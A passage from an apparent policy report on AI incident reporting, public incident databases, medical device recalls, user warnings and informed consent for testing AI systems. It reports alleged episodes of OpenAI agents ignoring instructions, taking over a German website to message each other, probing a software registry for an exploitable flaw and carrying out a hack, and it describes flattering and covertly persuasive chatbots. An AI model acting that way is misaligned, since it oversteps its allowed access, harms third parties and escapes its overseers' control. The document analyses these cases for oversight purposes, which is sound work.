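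More was reported under the EU's wider definition, including the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Two earlier episodes from May 2026 support that worry. In one, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took over a German website and used it for weeks to post messages to each other. In the other, independent security researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

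Neither episode became widely known until September. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website episode to the Commission. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI after the episode came to light, while Euractiv says that OpenAI never reported it. Both could be right if the Commission's report was the one about Hugging Face. The public learns so little from a confidential system that journalists in Brussels can disagree about whether a report exists.

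It isn't obvious that OpenAI had to report the website. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that it did, but points out that nobody died, no infrastructure failed and there was no clear harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event. Yet a safety engineer would want to be warned about agents that ignore instructions and coordinate on someone else's website before anything worse happened.

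Other industries call this a near miss. Hennis notes that the code mentions near misses as something for companies to consider when they reassess their risks, but requires them to report only serious incidents. To encourage reporting, the code also states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That probably makes a hesitant company more willing to report a borderline case, though it doesn't protect the company from embarrassment or a lawsuit.

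OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor for serious incidents in models still being trained or tested (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face attack well, but probably not the German website, which the agents used for posting messages. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would find the costs harder to bear. OpenAI may well benefit in this way, but the gap in the law is still real.

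Governments have also sought information instead of waiting for it to be reported. California's attorney general investigated the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). That month, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If incident reporting had worked as intended, the Commission would already have known most of this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California too must make sure its government receives enough information about serious incidents.

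### Public incident databases

Anyone can search public collections of AI incidents, which makes them useful where official reports are secret. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and editors check and group the submissions. Most of its entries are based on news articles. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds incidents by searching the news automatically.

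Both therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover, and the people who most need help getting a harm recognised are the least likely to appear in them. They will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but not a triage assistant that sends home a pensioner who dies that night, unless her family suspects the assistant and finds an interested reporter.

Trends in these databases are also easy to misread. Karathanasis cites an OECD figure that incidents and hazards involving generative AI had risen 53-fold since late 2022. But use of generative AI and press interest in it also grew greatly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If use had grown a hundredfold over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half.

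Sources define "incident" differently. If an AI agent is about to delete a hospital's patient records and a technician stops it, the AI Incident Database would count the case as an incident because it includes near harms. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and would call this a hazard. Under the EU AI Act, it would not be a serious incident because no serious harm resulted. When someone combines figures from different sources, or compares one country's official total with another's press coverage, any differences may reflect the definitions more than the AI systems.

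Collections of complaints and incident reports are much more useful for learning how AI systems fail than how often they fail. A hospital about to buy a triage assistant can look up how similar tools have gone wrong and test for the same faults, even if many cases are missing from the collection.

### Reports and recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices have had compulsory incident reporting for decades, so they give some idea of what well-established AI reporting might achieve. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers more than four million such reports. Manufacturers filed 71% of them on time. About 9% arrived more than six months after the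 manufacturer learned of the event, and many others had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. A regulator watching for a sudden rise in reports could miss it if a large manufacturer reported six months late.

Reports that do arrive often lack information an investigator needs. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%), but another 148 reports (35%) didn't contain enough information to decide. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 25% to about 60%. The usual form was designed for products like pumps and implants, and a nurse filling it in may be unable to tell which part of a machine's behaviour came from AI.

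AI errors are also easy to mistake for human ones. If a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also overlooks it, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis, and the manufacturer will never hear of the program's error.

Recalls are the clearest sign that someone has acted on a fault. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, much sooner than the typical drug warning.

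Early recalls suggest that some of these faults were common enough that testing with real patients would have caught them before sale. They also show that manufacturers can find and correct such faults fairly quickly. In the US, a "recall" may be only a software update, with the device still in use. But the absence of recalls for 94% of the devices is weak evidence that they are safe. A manufacturer recalls a device only after somebody has noticed a fault, and a hospital that never compares a program's answers with what later happened to its patients is unlikely to notice one.

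## User warnings

A company that learns of a harm can often publish a warning the same day, long before it has repaired the fault. Suppose the clinic's triage assistant sometimes mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and the company puts a line above every conversation: "This assistant can miss serious illness. If in doubt, call a doctor." The assistant still gives the same advice, so the warning can prevent harm only by changing how patients respond to that advice.

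### From the banner to the phone call

A man whose heart attack the assistant has mistaken for indigestion must notice the warning, understand it, believe that it might apply to him, know what to do, and do it. Suppose 80% of such patients notice it. Of those, 90% understand it, half of these believe it could apply to them, 80% of the believers know whom to call, and 70% of those make the call. The share who call is

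0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20.

With these invented figures, 80 of every 100 badly advised patients behave as if there were no warning. A banner that nobody could miss would raise the share who call from 20% to only 25%. If 80% of patients believed the warning instead of half, 32% would call, but changing what patients believe about their own chest pain is much harder than enlarging a banner.

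The warning also affects people who got good advice. Suppose the assistant rightly tells 1,000 people to rest at home for each one it tells wrongly, and 5% of those rightly advised go to hospital anyway because of the warning. For every 100 badly advised patients, the warning would then help 20 and cause 5,000 unnecessary visits, or 250 for each patient helped.

### Why engineers rank warnings last

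Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard first, then to guard people against whatever remains, and only then to warn them. The company could remove the hazard by changing the assistant so that it never tells anyone with chest pain to stay at home. The clinic could guard against it by having a nurse review every such recommendation. Both measures protect patients whether or not they are paying attention, though a guard can fail, for example when the nurse is tired. A warning works only if each patient does the right thing each time, and the patients in most danger may be the least able to, because they are in pain, frightened or reading in a second language.

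A company may still have reason to use controls lower in the ranking. Sending everyone with chest pain to hospital has drawbacks, and a warning can help protect users while engineers work on a fault. But a company that only warns users about a fault it could fix is relying on the weakest protection available.

### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

Experiments with language models can show how much a warning changes people's decisions. A useful experiment has to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because a warning that made people ignore all advice would eliminate the first mistake but make the second more common.

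In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people in the US two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer under the advice reminding them to verify it. For others, the words with the lowest model confidence were highlighted in red or pink.

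In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from a smaller model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Depending on their group, they saw no sign of the model's uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighted words.

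| Task | Warning | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | None | 56% | 34% |
| | Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| | Highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| Medical questions | None | 52% | 17% |
| | One score for the answer | 55% | 23% |
| | A score for each step | 52% | 18% |
| | Highlighted words | 57% | 11% |

The percentages for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the logic figures cover only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

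On the logic questions, the disclaimer did best. It significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad, although neither the change for good advice nor the change for bad advice was clearly significant alone. Highlighting made people more suspicious of both good and bad advice. If the model had been right in nine of every ten disagreements and people had behaved the same way, highlighting would have raised the share of wrong decisions from 36% to 47%. The rise in rejected good advice could be due to chance, but a company should want to rule out a real increase before it adds the highlights.

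The disclaimer's success didn't carry over to a second task, in which the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs. People counted as accepting the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it. With the disclaimer, acceptance of bad advice fell from 61% to 53% and rejection of good advice rose from 20% to 26%, but neither change was significant. With highlighting, the figures were 58% and 20%, almost the same as with no warning.

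On the medical questions, highlighting raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, the opposite of what its designers would want, and the group's accuracy did not improve. (A table in the paper gives the acceptance rate for wrong answers without a warning as 47%, not 52%, which would make the highlighting look worse.) Scores for each reasoning step left agreement about the same but discouraged people from checking. Participants who saw scores clicked a link in 32% of decisions, compared with 56% without scores, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%.

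One likely reason is that people treat unmarked text as safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking doubtful passages, warns that readers may reasonably infer that someone has checked the rest. The method is weakest on confident errors, where a model repeats the same false claim every time, so a patient could see a yellow mark on a harmless detail and none on the wrong dose.

Inaccurate warnings may be even worse. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), researchers reversed the labels on 10 of 20 texts, marking sound passages as doubtful and vice versa. Readers scored lower on quizzes about those texts than on quizzes about the other 10. This is only weak evidence, because the test was exploratory and the two sets of texts may have differed in difficulty.

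Giving users a way to check answers looks more promising than a general disclaimer, which doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, while adding explanations increased reliance on both. Sources help because readers can open them and check the answer.

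All these experiments were short. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and the paper acknowledges that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer. Participants also knew they were in a study, and those answering the logic questions had to think for themselves before they saw any advice. People who ask a chatbot about a rash are usually not in a study and usually have not thought the question through first.

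### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

A chatbot can influence users harmfully without making a factual error that they could look up. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a version of GPT-4o, instructed to take the user's side, about a real personal conflict. Some participants saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, one that also said it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or one that included both statements and mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

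The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and reduced their stated interest in using it again, but people remained about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible. The warning about agreement lowered users' belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a range from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter.

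This matters for cases like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. A banner might have made users think less of ChatGPT while they kept following its advice, and that would have looked like progress in a survey about trust. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies need to improve the model's behaviour. A 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, similarly argues that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. It cites Bo and colleagues as the most direct evidence, but their disclaimer did change behaviour on one task, so the flattery experiment seems to fit the claim better.

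A more specific warning can reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, even though 97.8% of people later remembered the label. When a card shown before the chat also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

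The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without the label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to one. The quoted instructions gave people new information that was directly relevant to how they should treat the arguments. A warning that halves persuasion may also halve the effect of sound arguments. Neither this experiment nor the one on flattery can show how often people wrongly rejected good advice, because neither scored the chatbot's statements as right or wrong.

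### The decline of medical disclaimers

Companies have been dropping some warnings, although the size of the decline depends on what counts as a warning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the four 2025 models.

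The years refer to when companies released the models, but the researchers tested them all between February and April 2025. The size of the decline is uncertain because there was only one model for 2022 and companies differed widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Even the 2022 model rarely gave disclaimers where a mistake could be most dangerous. It gave them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

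For questions about mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the paper reports that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. The rate still fell, but probably by less than the paper reports.

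Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers, because it also counts advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues do not. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested newer models on back pain, found disclaimers in 207 of 250 answers to written questions but only 14 of 50 answers involving images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in at most 12% of its answers about mammograms. The wording of the question and the version of the model evidently have a large effect on how often disclaimers appear.

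The broader definition may be more useful, because "See a doctor today" gives a patient something to do, while "I am not a doctor" mostly repeats what she knows. Neither warning helps much if it appears as often on good answers as on bad ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about an eye problem carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

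The decline in disclaimers doesn't by itself prove that chatbots have become more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. But a company that removes a warning should have evidence that users weren't relying on it, and nobody has published such evidence for these models.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen the safeguards on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the regulator had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The regulator also found that Autopilot's weak system for keeping drivers engaged, combined with its permissive design, had left a "critical safety gap" (Carrier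 Management, 2024).

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards* lists more prominent visual alerts, further alerts when the driver switches on automatic steering, and extra checks near traffic lights and away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to automatic steering. This last measure is a guard because it works even if the driver ignores every alert, but most of the remedy still depended on drivers responding.

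On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It had learned of 20 crashes involving updated cars, and Tesla had stated that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also tested updated cars with the driver-facing camera covered. It found no difference between the updated and old software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

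Without mileage figures, twenty crashes in about four months do not show that the update failed. The covered-camera test is better evidence because it shows a situation in which the new alerts came no sooner than the old ones.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures how many cars can display the new alerts, which is only the first step toward making them safer. In a recall that replaces a cracked bolt, the same figure would come close to measuring how many cars were safe. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry.

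### Reminders that a companion is not human

Lawmakers have also required warnings for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California sets the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, and adds a reminder to take a break. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require repeated reminders.

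Supporters of the reminders expect people to become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it cannot feel anything for them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point to studies in which people knew that their companion was not human and grew strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. A lonely person may also feel lonelier after a reminder that their one source of comfort isn't a person. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died had expressed this wish in their last message.

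The argument that reminders do little is stronger than the argument that they do harm. The experiments on flattery and persuasion both found that a plain AI label had no measurable effect. No trial has yet shown that reminders increase distress, and one tragic message is not enough to establish how often they do.

There are also arguments for the laws. Both experiments used adults in short conversations, while lawmakers worry most about children and about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours. A seven-year-old, or a man in a manic episode who believes the chatbot is alive, may not know that it isn't human, as the adults in the experiments did. A suggestion to take a break also gives users something to do, unlike the statement "I am not human." Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves think reminders can be useful in some contexts, and want research on when to send them. A company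 could do that research now by randomly varying the timing of reminders and measuring users' distress and hours of use, with clinicians ready to stop the trial.

### Where warnings are worth having

Even a warning that prevents little harm can help people choose. A patient who learns that the assistant sometimes misses heart attacks may ask for a nurse instead, and she is entitled to that information even if most people would not use it. Warnings can also lead people to report harm, since families can learn that AI was involved and where to report a mistake from a notice that names the assistant and gives a number for complaints.

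A warning is most likely to protect people when it is specific, arrives at the moment of decision and tells them what to do. The clinic could drop its permanent banner and show one message only to patients whom the assistant sends home with stomach or chest pain: "Heart attacks can feel like indigestion. If the pain spreads to your arm or jaw, call an ambulance now." Few patients would see this message, so it would lose its effect more slowly than the banner and frighten fewer people with a sprained ankle. The warning also has to be true, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of a chatbot's purpose to be binding and open to audit.

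### Testing a warning before relying on it

Before the clinic can claim in its safety case that this message reduces harm, it has to compare patients who see the message with similar patients who don't, counting how many badly advised patients in each group get care and how many well-advised ones go to hospital unnecessarily. Asking whether people noticed the message or trust the assistant less would not be enough, because people in the experiments noticed the warnings and trusted the assistant less without changing what they did. The clinic should also repeat the measurement after some months, and do it separately for the patients most at risk, such as those who are elderly or read the language poorly.

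Real-world use will rarely supply enough cases to test whether a warning works. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant wrongly sends home one urgent patient in 5,000, and the clinic wants to know whether a warning reduces the share of these patients who follow the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, it would need nearly 400 wrongly advised patients with the warning and as many without it. Finding them would take almost four million urgent patients, or more than 2,000 years at five a day. The clinic would also have to withhold the warning from half of the patients it was meant to protect.

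The clinic can instead recruit volunteers, show them invented cases with planted errors, and ask what they would do. This can be done within weeks, but volunteers are not in pain and know that their answers have no consequences. The result is better treated as an upper limit on what the warning achieves with real patients. If the clinic has no such result, its safety case should assume that the warning prevents no harm.

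## Informed consent to being exposed

Informed consent requires patients to agree to bear a risk, not just to be warned of it. If a clinic tries an AI triage assistant on patients who have signed consent forms, the forms can help show that the clinic was entitled to do so. They are not evidence that the assistant is safe, because a signature doesn't change how often it errs.

### What valid consent requires

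The rules come mostly from medical research. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, compares three codes for experiments on people: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, the Helsinki Declaration for doctors, and the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the US. Consent of the kind they describe has four elements:

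- **Information.** The patient learns that a program will advise her, what could go wrong and, as far as anyone knows, how often.
- **Understanding.** She takes this in, which she may not do if she is in pain or the form is in her second language.
- **Voluntariness.** She can refuse without losing something she needs. If the alternative to the assistant is a six-hour wait, her choice is not very free.
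- **Freedom to withdraw.** She can change her mind halfway through and ask for a nurse.

Consent doesn't relieve the people running an experiment of their other duties. Under the Helsinki Declaration, a doctor remains responsible for a patient's health even after the patient consents. The Nuremberg Code also requires experimenters to avoid unnecessary harm, so a company that could have found a fault by testing its system on past cases can't excuse itself by pointing to signed consent forms.

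### Consent under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* turns these elements into a procedure for companies that test high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. The company must first tell each person, clearly and concisely:

- what the test is, what it is for and what inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions of the test and how long that person will take part
- that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
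- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions
- the test's EU-wide identification number and whom to contact.

The company must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. An inspector can use this record to check that the person consented before the exposure, but not that they understood what they were agreeing to.

The list mentions "possible inconvenience" but not possible injury. Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* gives a broader definition, which requires that people know all aspects of the test relevant to their decision. A known chance of missing a heart attack is plainly relevant, but a company that copied the five items into a form could leave out that risk, which patients most need to know about.

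The duty under Article 61 also ends with the test. It no longer applies once the company puts the system on the market, even though many more people may then be exposed.

The EU AI Act exempts law enforcement from obtaining consent where asking for it would prevent the test. For example, if police want to try a program that profiles suspects in a drug investigation, asking the suspects would alert them. In such cases, neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the people involved, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. The safest way to comply would be to run the program in shadow mode, where no officer acts on its output.

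These conditions are strict but hard for outsiders to check. People who don't know about a test can't complain that it harmed them. Companies register law-enforcement tests in a non-public section of the EU database. Deleting the data protects suspects' privacy, but it also removes records that could show whether the program affected anyone. The exception therefore relies heavily on the authority that approves and inspects the test.

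### Terms of service and public betas

Accepting a chatbot's terms of service meets these standards poorly. The terms may include the information, but few people read them. The consent form for one US government driving study, NHTSA's *Informed Consent Document*, takes an estimated 20 minutes to complete, while a chatbot user can click "I agree" in a second. Users also accept the terms once for everything the company may later do, whereas Article 61 requires agreement to a particular test. A user who doesn't know she has been given an experimental version can't withdraw from the experiment except by giving up the chatbot.

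Exposure to a deployed AI system is more voluntary for some people than for others. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays can easily stop, but an employee whose manager requires them to use one can't. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) treat the introduction of AI and robots into workplaces as a social experiment, partly for reasons like this and partly because nobody can fully predict the effects on the people who work with them.

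Developers are more candid when they release a public beta, in which users try unfinished software. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, discuss Tesla's automated driving features, many of which had carried the "beta" label for years. Drivers can see from the label that the software may have faults, and they choose whether to switch it on. But people learned the word from software with less dangerous faults, such as losing a document. Millar and Heppner doubt that drivers fully appreciate the risk or their own part in the test, and point to evidence that the drivers had no formal training. PAVE, a coalition that promotes public education about automated vehicles, calls it "dangerous" to use untrained consumers to validate beta software on public roads.

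Even a driver who understood all of this could consent only for herself, and not for the cyclist in front of her.

### People nobody can ask

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, point out that passengers can give informed consent before getting into a driverless car, but that a company can't feasibly ask everyone the car might hit. When NHTSA approved a demonstration by the robotaxi company Zoox, the plan was to notify pedestrians through press releases, lists of questions and answers, and community outreach. A pedestrian who reads the press release has some information but can refuse only by avoiding the streets.

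EU law may not require a company to get a pedestrian's consent either. The AI Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which describes a passenger much better than a person crossing the road.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The software failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was distracted. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its experimental software was driving. In simulations described in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 scenarios and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Millar and Heppner draw from medicine the principle that an experiment should leave existing safeguards in place. Following it would have helped Herzberg and required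 no one's consent.

The people who can't refuse exposure may also be the most exposed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that the paper acknowledges is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls. Residents there bore a large share of the incidents, though the count doesn't show that robotaxis behaved worse in that area.

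Job applicants are easier to reach, but their agreement may not be voluntary. If an employer tests a program that ranks applications, an applicant may fear that refusing to take part will make her look difficult. To give her a real choice, the employer would need to have her application reviewed instead by people who don't know whether she refused or was never asked.

Chatbots affect people who never use them. Suppose a woman describes her husband's late nights to a chatbot, which replies that he is probably having an affair and that she should leave. If the chatbot is wrong, much of the harm falls on him, but he has agreed to nothing and may never know that it was involved. Asking him first would betray her confidence. The company can protect him only by making the chatbot more careful about people it knows only from a user's account.

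### Public release as a social experiment

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asked why a new cancer drug needs years of trials when Apple could simply start selling the iPhone, whose effects on society were just as uncertain. Van de Poel answers that releasing such a technology is already an experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He calls a technology experimental if there is too little experience of its use to assess its risks and benefits, as was the case with Google's computerised glasses but is not with a new bridge of a familiar design.

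Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. Engineers can easily change a new technology but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, society may depend on it too much to change it. Better prediction can't fully solve this, because some effects will surprise everyone. Van de Poel therefore favours gradual release with monitoring, so that people can learn about the effects while the technology is still easy to change. Since this exposes people to unknown harm, he thinks it should meet ethical conditions like those for medical experiments.

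He doesn't include individual consent among them, for three reasons. A company often can't identify everyone affected. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over something that might benefit millions. And nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown.

Instead, he proposes sixteen conditions, including approval by democratically legitimate bodies. Since a majority could vote to put all the risk on a few people, he adds that subjects should be informed, have a say in the experiment and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation. The withdrawal condition brings back part of the original problem, because a pedestrian can't withdraw from a road test without leaving town. The other safeguards matter more in such cases.

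Koopman reaches a similar position from engineering. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) describes early deployment as a possible transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. If a car is more dangerous than a human driver while it learns, today's pedestrians face more risk so that later ones can be safer. In the 2021 discussion, Widen said that deploying cars in the hope that they will improve looks like using people as "guinea pigs", and Koopman asked whether companies hoping for large profits should decide for themselves which test risks are acceptable.

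Koopman would have companies prove that they are taking care, rather than seek consent as a medical researcher would. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he asked Congress to make companies follow their industry's own safety standards, including one for road testing, and to give them an explicit duty of care towards other road users. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which he co-wrote, proposes a safety case to show that the human supervisor in a test car stays alert, handles failures adequately and faces the kind of failures a person can handle.

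The last condition matters because better software can make a test more dangerous. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses one in 1,000 of them. The car makes an uncorrected mistake every million miles. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and misses one in 50, uncorrected mistakes happen every 500,000 miles, twice as often.

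### Arguments for going ahead anyway

Manufacturers don't normally ask bystanders for consent before selling a product such as a new model of van, and requiring it would stop almost all trade. This is a good argument against demanding individual consent for every release, but it is weaker for experimental systems. Pedestrians accept vans partly because people have long experience of them, and partly because there are driving tests, insurance and courts. A company that wants the same treatment for a new kind of driver should have comparable evidence and accept comparable liability.

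Collective approval can stand in for some of the missing consent. Goedicke and colleagues compare road tests with research on emergency treatments, where an unconscious patient can't consent. US rules allow such research if a review board approves it, with safeguards that include consulting the community beforehand and publishing the results. Approval by public authorities could serve a similar purpose for driverless cars, but only if the authorities have the facts. Goedicke and colleagues therefore want companies to share their test data. California regulators could not make an informed decision about Cruise while its account of the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The approving body should also represent the people at risk. Koopman told Congress that states had been overriding local regulation, which can leave a city's residents exposed to tests that their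 council opposes.

The most serious reply is that delay also kills people, and those killed by human drivers didn't consent to that risk either. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues from the principle that we should reduce road deaths if we can keep most of the benefits of driving. 4brad's *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* applies similar reasoning to testing, weighing a small risk to "unwitting members of the public" against the immense number of lives that success could save.

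Koopman and Widen answer that nobody can measure a fleet's effect on deaths in its first years, so the promised benefit is a forecast. They also object to judging safety by total deaths alone. In an example from *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school crossing by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. Few people would call that acceptable, despite the lower total.

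The evidence has since shifted in favour of the reply, at least for Waymo. Its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so the company can argue that taking them off the roads they already serve would lead to more injuries. A new company can't rely on that record, and Waymo didn't have it when it began. The argument from lives saved therefore supports expanding a proven system much more strongly than it supports the first test of an unproven one.

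Opponents of testing can also overstate their case. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a co-author of a forthcoming book, who says that a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless-car trials would surely have been halted. Whether it would have been halted depends on how many people die in the comparison group. A trial of a heart drug may continue after many deaths if as many or more patients die without the drug.

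### Two experiments without consent

Two studies of online influence show what can happen when researchers don't ask for consent. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published one in 2014, and researchers at the University of Zurich ran the other on Reddit, a discussion forum site, until early 2025.

| | Facebook | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 689,003 users, for one week in 2012 | Users of a debating forum with about 3.8 million members, over four months |
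| What researchers did | Hid some positive or some negative posts from users' feeds | Posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments under false identities |
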